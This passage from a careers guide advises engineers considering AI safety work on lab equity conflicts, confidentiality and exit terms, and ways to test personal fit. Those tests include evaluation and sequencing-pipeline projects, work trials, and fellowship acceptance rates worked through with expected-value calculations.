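An engineer who joins a lab to reduce risk has to keep judging whether she is succeeding, and the job can make that harder, most obviously by giving her shares in the company. For example, an engineer with 10,000 Anthropic shares would have lost $138,000 on paper within a week of the first day's close. If she helps decide whether a safeguard is good enough for a major launch, she knows that a delay could cost her money.

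An engineer's own report is unlikely to move her lab's share price much, and some employees insist they don't think about the price when they argue for caution. But people don't always notice what influences them. She could pledge her shares to charity, though she might then want the price to rise for the charity's sake. Colleagues may find her more persuasive if she owns shares, because she would lose money with them if the price fell, while people outside the company will probably trust her more if she owns none.

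Selling early reduces the conflict, but The Tech Portal reports that non-founder employees could sell at most 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. Engineers at nonprofits may have a much weaker version of the same problem through their pensions. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index-tracking funds will buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year, so many ordinary pensions will own a little of the company.

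#### OpenAI's former exit terms

Shares in a lab can keep former employees from criticising it. Until May 2024, when OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry, departing employees risked losing their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed, so someone who asked former staff about OpenAI in 2023 could have heard nothing bad without knowing why.

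Ordinary confidentiality can have a similar effect. In June 2024, current and former lab employees complained in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A lab has good reasons to keep model weights and security flaws confidential, but an agreement that also covers evidence of danger is a problem.

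Some staff still seem cautious about speaking publicly. Nearly a quarter of the people on akrolsmir's launch-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures (2026) were anonymous (267 of 1,134), though some may just value their privacy. Before accepting an offer, an engineer should read the confidentiality and exit terms, and ask in writing what she could publish about AI risk without the company's approval.

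#### Colleagues, and when to leave

Colleagues may affect her judgement more than money does, because she will hear their views every day. Todd warns that most people can't bear to stay for more than a couple of years at a company whose mission they reject. He says nearly everyone who was especially worried about safety has left OpenAI, but that seems exaggerated. Leo Gao, who wrote beside his signature on the letter that the world was in a "deadly race", still worked there in July 2026.

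Todd also points out how convenient it is to conclude that the best way to help the world is a well-paid job at a famous company. He suggests that an engineer have friends who will challenge that conclusion, and that she give them a written commitment about what would make her reconsider. She might promise, for example, to look for another job if her team spends two quarters mainly on product launches, or if the company releases a model that failed one of its own safety tests. She needs to write this down before she starts, because her standards may slip too gradually for her to notice.

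She also has to be able to afford to leave. The 2023 version of the 80,000 Hours review recommended saving at least six to twelve months of living costs. At a lab she could probably save that within a year or two, provided she doesn't take on a mortgage she could pay only on a lab salary.

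## How to test personal fit before committing

An engineer can learn a good deal about a new field before she resigns from her current job. Some tests take an evening, while others take months and may require her to move house. It makes sense to start with the quick, easy ones, because if a few weekends clearly show that the work doesn't suit her, she can skip the rest.

| Test | Rough cost | What she can learn | What she can't |
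|---|---|---|---|
| Reading advertisements and talking to staff | 5–10 hours | Whether the daily duties appeal to her | Whether she would do them well |
| A short course | 30 hours for BlueDot's | Whether the arguments about risk persuade her | Whether she would enjoy the engineering |
| A small project | 30–40 hours | Whether she still likes the work when it is slow | How she would work with a team or a lab's private systems |
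| Applying | 2–22 hours each, and perhaps a year's wait after a rejection | Whether an employer wants her now | Usually, why it turned her down |
| A short contract or work trial | A day to some weeks | How she gets on with that team's code and people | Whether she would still like it after a year |
| A fellowship or residency | Usually two to six months | Whether she can produce research with a supervisor | What a permanent job at a lab is like |

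The hours for conversations and projects are suggestions. Applying often takes less time than a course, but it comes later in the table because a rejection can prevent an engineer from reapplying to that employer for a year.

### Advertisements, conversations and a course

An engineer could start by collecting ten job advertisements, hiding the employers' names, and marking every duty she would be happy to do each week. If she marks only the paragraphs about the mission, she may like the cause more than the job. Asking staff what they did yesterday will probably tell her more than asking whether they like working there. Because the people who disliked the work most have probably left, she should also talk to a former employee.

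A 30-hour BlueDot course tests her motivation. If she finishes it and still thinks the danger is exaggerated, she has little reason to accept lower pay to reduce it. But the certificate won't distinguish her from many other applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examines rejection letters from more than 20 programmes and finds that almost half recommend BlueDot, sometimes to people who have already taken its courses.

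### Two projects to try at home

Both projects below resemble advertised jobs, and each has a time limit. The engineer can use a coding agent to write most of the code, as she would at work, but she should check the results herself.

#### Running and extending a model evaluation (30 hours)

Inspect, the open-source framework that SecureBio uses for its evaluations, has a public collection of tests. The engineer picks a harmless one with automatic scoring, such as a set of reasoning problems, and a cheap model to run it on. If the test lets the model run code, she should use a container that can't reach her files.

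1. In the first five hours, she gets 50 questions to run from start to finish, with a spending limit of perhaps $50.

2. Over the next ten, she reads all 50 transcripts and judges each answer before looking at the program's score. Suppose the program counts 30 answers as correct, but she finds six more that it rejected because of their formatting. The model's real score is 72 percent, not 60.

3. She then spends ten hours fixing the fault or changing one thing, such as letting the model check its own answer. She runs the old and new versions three times each to see how much the scores vary by chance.

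4. In the last five hours, she writes two pages on what she found and what could be wrong with it, and sends any fix to the people who maintain the test.

It is a good sign if one odd transcript makes her want to read the others, or if she distrusts a result she had hoped for. If she skims the transcripts and spends 20 hours polishing the results page, evaluation work may bore her, though she might still enjoy building tools for the people who do it.

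#### Speeding up a sequencing pipeline (40 hours)

For this project, the engineer needs an open-source pipeline for metagenomic data and a public dataset, cut down to a million read pairs so that a full run is quick and cheap. She allows ten hours for installation because these pipelines combine programs by many groups. If the pipeline still doesn't run by then, she sends the maintainers a correction to their instructions and stops.

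Once it runs, she times each step. Suppose the run takes 60 minutes, including 40 to match reads to known viruses and five to trim them. Halving the matching time saves 20 minutes, but making the trimming five times as fast saves only four. She works on the slowest step, then checks that the faster version finds exactly the same reads, because a few dropped reads could be the only trace of a new virus. She also tests whether it is still faster on ten million read pairs.

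An engineer who suits this work will probably want to know what the reads are and why some appear twice. If odd file formats constantly irritate her, that is a bad sign, because the job involves a lot of them. If she enjoys making the pipeline faster but doesn't care what it finds, she could do similar work elsewhere for more money.

A single project can mislead an engineer about her fit, because she may have picked a dull one or enjoyed the novelty. If the result is unclear, she could try something more structured. A May 2026 guide, *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, recommends BlueDot's 30-hour project sprint and the three-day hackathons run by Apart, a research group. A hackathon would also give her some experience of working with other people in the field.

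### When to apply

Anthropic has a 12-month wait before rejected candidates can reapply, which can be shorter if their skills or experience have materially changed. The company doesn't define a material change or tell rejected candidates what they did badly.

Because a rejected engineer may have to wait a year to reapply, a short delay is worthwhile if she can fix an obvious weakness quickly. Suppose she has a 5 percent chance of an offer now, and a three-month project would raise it to 10 percent. If she applies now, does the project and reapplies in a year, her chance of at least one offer is 14.5 percent. If she does the project first, applies in three months and reapplies a year later, it is 19 percent. When the preparation would take a year or more, applying while she prepares still makes sense, because the wait will be over by the time she is ready.

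She can also practise by interviewing with an employer she would be glad to join but that isn't her first choice. If Anthropic then makes her an offer, she doesn't have to answer at once, because the company gives candidates time to finish other interviews.

Fellowships sometimes explain their decisions better than Anthropic does. MATS sent long, personal comments on a work test to one applicant who reached its third round, although a language model wrote much of the feedback. But *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* finds that many programmes send all rejected applicants the same letter, however close they came, and that nearly all advise people to reapply. That advice alone is therefore no evidence that an applicant nearly got in.

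### Work trials and short contracts

In a work trial, a candidate does paid, realistic work for between a day and a few weeks before the employer decides whether to hire them. Some employers use a shorter trial task instead. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) used one to hire a full-stack engineer. Of the 48 people it interviewed, 45 passed, but only eight of the 35 who did the trial task passed it. Nearly all the rejections after the initial application screen were based on the task. This doesn't show that the task picked the best engineers, because CEA never saw how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

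Some people MATS Research interviewed wanted four-week trials purely for hiring. They thought they could screen four or five times as many candidates this way as through a fellowship, though the candidates would produce less research. Others wanted programmes longer than the usual three months. Both requests make sense. Four weeks is long enough to see how someone copes with an unfamiliar codebase, which is most of what a team needs to know about an infrastructure engineer, but it is too short to show whether a researcher chooses good questions.

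The interviewees also wanted calibrated references, which come from people whose past recommendations an employer can check against how those candidates turned out. They suggested that a mentor whom employers know give each departing fellow a standard assessment of research taste, speed, communication and independence. An engineer starting a trial can ask to receive a written assessment at the end, whether or not she gets the job.

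Few people with a job can take four weeks off, so a small evening contract may be more realistic. An engineer considering one should first check that her employment contract allows outside work and, if she is on a work visa, whether she may work for anyone else.

Unpaid work is riskier. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months in which she treated her paid web development like a side project. She redesigned one organisation's events page and rebuilt another's site for free. By June she had promising leads but no contract. She had also heard of organisations exploiting people who feel they must work for nothing to get hired. Someone replying to her post suggested short paid projects instead, which would give the organisation something useful and both sides a better idea of the fit.

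Marais had often heard that she should write publicly, but she doubted this advice. Ben West, who hires for such jobs, shared her doubts and thought candidates should "clearly demonstrate success" at the work they want to do. For an engineer, that usually means writing code that other people use.

### How well selection predicts performance

Employers are not very good at predicting who will do well. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even the best methods of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with job performance. At a correlation of 0.4, for example, an assessment would account for only 16 percent of the variation in performance.

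MATS checked its own predictions by comparing applications with the ratings that mentors later gave the successful applicants (MATS, 2026). The figures are rough because the analysis has usable ratings for only about 55 to 70 fellows in each intake, and some of its summaries don't match its numbers. It is also unsigned and reads like an internal document.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that scores on a timed coding test predicted fairly well who got in across three intakes. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 percent of the time. But among the applicants who became fellows, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

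Coding tests may still be useful despite this result. MATS has no ratings for the people it rejected, and an applicant who got in despite a poor score probably had some other strength. The test may identify people who can't program well enough even if it can't rank the rest. Mentors were also rating research, so the score might predict performance better in an ordinary engineering job.

The whole application predicted mentors' ratings better than the coding test alone, but how well it did so varied between intakes. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, it explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in the three intakes. Some of this explained variation is probably due to chance, because there were so few fellows and several measures for each. MATS concludes that it can identify the weakest applicants, but that ranking the strongest fifth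 is largely guesswork.

An engineer who passes every stage of a hiring process except the last has learned very little about her fit. She has more reason to doubt her fit if several employers reject her at the first stage, although the problem could still be a badly written application.

### Fellowships and residencies

#### What they select for

Most technical fellowships select for research skills, so an excellent software engineer can do badly when applying. In summer 2026, MATS based half of an applicant's score for its main track (experiments on models) on research skills, 35 percent on technical ability and 15 percent on soft skills. Software engineering made up less than a third of the technical part, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so it counted for about a tenth of the total. A rejection from MATS is therefore weak evidence about whether an engineer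 could build safeguards at a lab.

However, mentors working on how to supervise and control models gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills than other mentors did, so they are a good choice for an engineer. It is probably worth applying to more than one or two mentors. MATS says that applying widely helps mainly because strong applicants do it, but in its statistical model, the number of mentors mattered more than the applicant's score (MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*).

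A thoughtful account of the risks can also help. In *Lateral workshop applications*, the reviewers decided to interview nearly everyone who described the field's priorities clearly.

#### Acceptance rates

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which relied on data its author had not yet published. MATS had 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7 percent.

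A programme's acceptance rate depends on whom it counts as an applicant. *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, but the 2025 rate is about 7 percent among those who completed every stage.

Someone with a 3 percent chance at each of ten fellowships has a 26 percent chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.97¹⁰) only if the ten decisions are independent. They are not, because the programmes read the same CV, often contact the same referees and look for similar things. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* complains that programmes keep reviewing the same promising people.

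A commenter on Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* suspected that a few applicants have a very good chance and most have almost none. Suppose a tenth of applicants have a 21 percent chance of an offer each time they apply and the rest have 1 percent, for an average of 3 percent. After ten applications, about 91 percent of the strong group and 10 percent of the rest would have at least one offer. The overall average would be 18 percent, compared with 26 percent if every applicant had a 3 percent chance each time.

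She doesn't know which group she is in, but the replies will help her find out. In this example, five rejections lower her chance at the sixth programme from 3 percent to about 1.7 percent, so applying again unchanged is less promising than it looks. People who reapply to MATS do better than newcomers. In summer 2026, 15.2 percent of them were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. But MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* notes that those who came close the first time may be the most likely to return.

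Applications also take time. Pivotal, a research fellowship in London, estimates that its application takes two to four hours. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours spent on a MATS application that ended without an offer, including 13 on applications to individual mentors. Much of the text could be reused in other applications.

#### What happens to fellows

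MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* suggests a similar figure for nine programmes, but it covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, an estimated third to half of all alumni. Fellows who left the field may be less likely to list it. The analysis was also done quickly, using AI tools and one person's judgement of what counts as AI safety.

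Surveys have a similar weakness. MATS reports that only 46 percent of alumni from its first four programmes answered its 2024 survey, and that some of those who did were working on AI capabilities, including two who helped train new models at Anthropic. An engineer who worries about speeding up AI can't assume that a safety fellowship will lead to a safety job.

Even if the 80 percent figure were reliable, it would not show how much a fellowship helps, because programmes this selective choose people who might have found jobs anyway. In a later, voluntary survey of 123 MATS alumni, respondents credited the programme more with giving them connections and a stronger résumé than with teaching them skills (MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*). An engineer who already has a reference from the field may therefore gain less than one who knows nobody in it.

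Anthropic's own fellowship leads more directly to a job. According to Anthropic, more than 40 percent of the first cohort joined the company full-time. But the autumn 2025 cohort had 32 places for more than 2,000 applicants. If 40 percent of that cohort also joined, fewer than one applicant in 150 got a job this way. Fellows mostly use public models and computers outside the company, so they learn less about the lab's internal systems than an employee would.

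#### Routes for experienced engineers and security staff

Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists several programmes for people who already have a career. The table combines terms from her November 2026 list with details from the programmes and the *Roadmap*.

| Programme | Most suitable for | Length and pay | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Engineers who want to try research without leaving a job | About 3 months, part-time and unpaid | About 20% |
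| MATS | People moving into research, including biosecurity since autumn 2026 | 10–12 weeks, about $5,000 a month | 5.7% in summer 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows | Strong Python programmers, with tracks in safety and security | 4 months, paid | At most 1.6% in autumn 2025 |
| Astra | People moving into full-time safety work, with or without experience in it | 5 months, $8,400 a month | Not published |
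| Anthropic Residency | Established technical leaders | 6 weeks to 6 months, paid | Not published |
| M3 | Senior security professionals | A paid fellowship | Not published |

The SPAR rate is for people who apply to three to five projects. A security engineer could also consider the AI Security Bootcamp, which has a course in San Francisco in January 2027. Another option is the security track of Anthropic's fellowship, which Anthropic described as work on using AI to defend code and infrastructure.

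Infrastructure engineers shouldn't assume that a specialised track is easier to enter. MATS made only six offers to the 277 people who chose its computing infrastructure track in summer 2026, about 2 percent. (Applicants could choose several tracks.)

For someone with a good salary, the largest cost of a fellowship is usually the income she gives up. Pivotal's calculator estimates the value of applying like this:

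chance of success × (stipend and benefits + other value of the fellowship − value of what she would otherwise do) + value of the information − cost of applying

In one of Pivotal's examples, an applicant has a 10 percent chance of getting a place worth £7,500 in stipend and benefits and £10,000 in other value. She would otherwise earn £16,000, so the place would leave her £1,500 better off. Her three hours of applying are valued at £180, and Pivotal values the information she gains from the attempt at £10. The expected value of applying is therefore 0.1 × £1,500 + £10 − £180, or −£20. If she finishes the application in two hours, it rises to £40.

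An engineer on £150,000 a year would give up about £26,000 in salary during a nine-week fellowship. Even with the £9,500 that Pivotal counts for senior fellows, the experience would have to be worth more than £16,500 to her, which it could be if it leads to years of better work. But if she already has the skills for a safeguards or security job, she should probably apply for the job first. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* says that some of the people programmes turn down are overqualified, and suggests that a job might suit them better.

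### A worked decision

Suppose an engineer thinks her current job does 1 unit of good a year. A new path would do 3 units a year if she suits it and none if she doesn't, and she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she suits it. Moving would do 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units a year on average, so without more information she should stay.

Now suppose she can first take a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time.

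1. The chance that she suits the path and the test correctly encourages her is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

2. The chance that she doesn't suit it and the test wrongly encourages her is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

3. So there is a 38 percent chance that the test encourages her. If it does, the chance that she suits the path is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63 percent. Moving is then worth about 1.9 a year, so she moves.

4. If the test discourages her, which has a 62 percent chance, she stays in a job worth 1.

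5. The average value is 0.24 × 3 + 0.62 × 1 = 1.34.

The test raises the expected value from 1 to 1.34 a year. A perfect test would raise it to 1.6, and one that is right 60 percent of the time would raise it only to 1.08. A test that is right less than about 54 percent of the time isn't worth following. Spending three months away from her job would lose 0.25 units, which is most of the first year's gain, but that loss matters much less if the decision affects the next five years. Testing on a few weekends would take no time from her job.

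The calculation assumes she can't come back. Suppose instead that after one bad year she could return to an equally good job. Over five years, moving without a test would be worth 15 units if she suits the path and 4 if she doesn't, or 7.3 on average, compared with 5 for staying. Even if the test discouraged her, trying the new job would be slightly better than staying. Careful testing is therefore most valuable to people who would find it hard to go back.

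#### Savings, visas and family

Her savings partly determine how hard it would be to go back. The *Roadmap* estimates that moving into AI safety research takes several months if all goes well, and a year or more in the median case. Someone who resigns with six months' savings may have to give up before she has had a fair test of her fit. Coefficient Giving and BlueDot offer grants for this transition, and she should apply for one before she resigns.

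Visa rules can make even a short test risky. Anthropic says it sponsors visas for employees in eligible roles but not for its fellows, who need their own right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. An engineer whose right to stay depends on her current employer could lose it by resigning for a four-month fellowship. She should get legal advice before she gives notice, and would probably be safer moving directly to an employer that can sponsor her.

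The calculation should also include the burden on her family. If the burden of moving is equivalent to losing 0.5 units a year, the expected value with the test falls from 1.34 to 1.15, because she has a 38 percent chance of moving. A partner may find three months alone with the children harder than a permanent change of job in the same city. The couple should agree in advance how much income and time the family can spare.

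#### A stopping rule

It helps to write down a limit before starting, because people who have put months into a career change find it hard to judge whether to continue, especially when the next application might succeed. An engineer with a full-time job might decide to spend no more than 150 hours over six months, including one of the projects above and five applications. She would stop if she couldn't make herself finish the project, or if none of the applications led to an interview or a work test. She could then stay in her job and look again in a year, or try a different kind of role.

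The rule should also say when to go ahead, or she may keep taking courses because they feel safer than applying. She might promise to apply for three jobs within a month if she finishes the project, wants to do another, and gets an encouraging reply from someone who does the work professionally.
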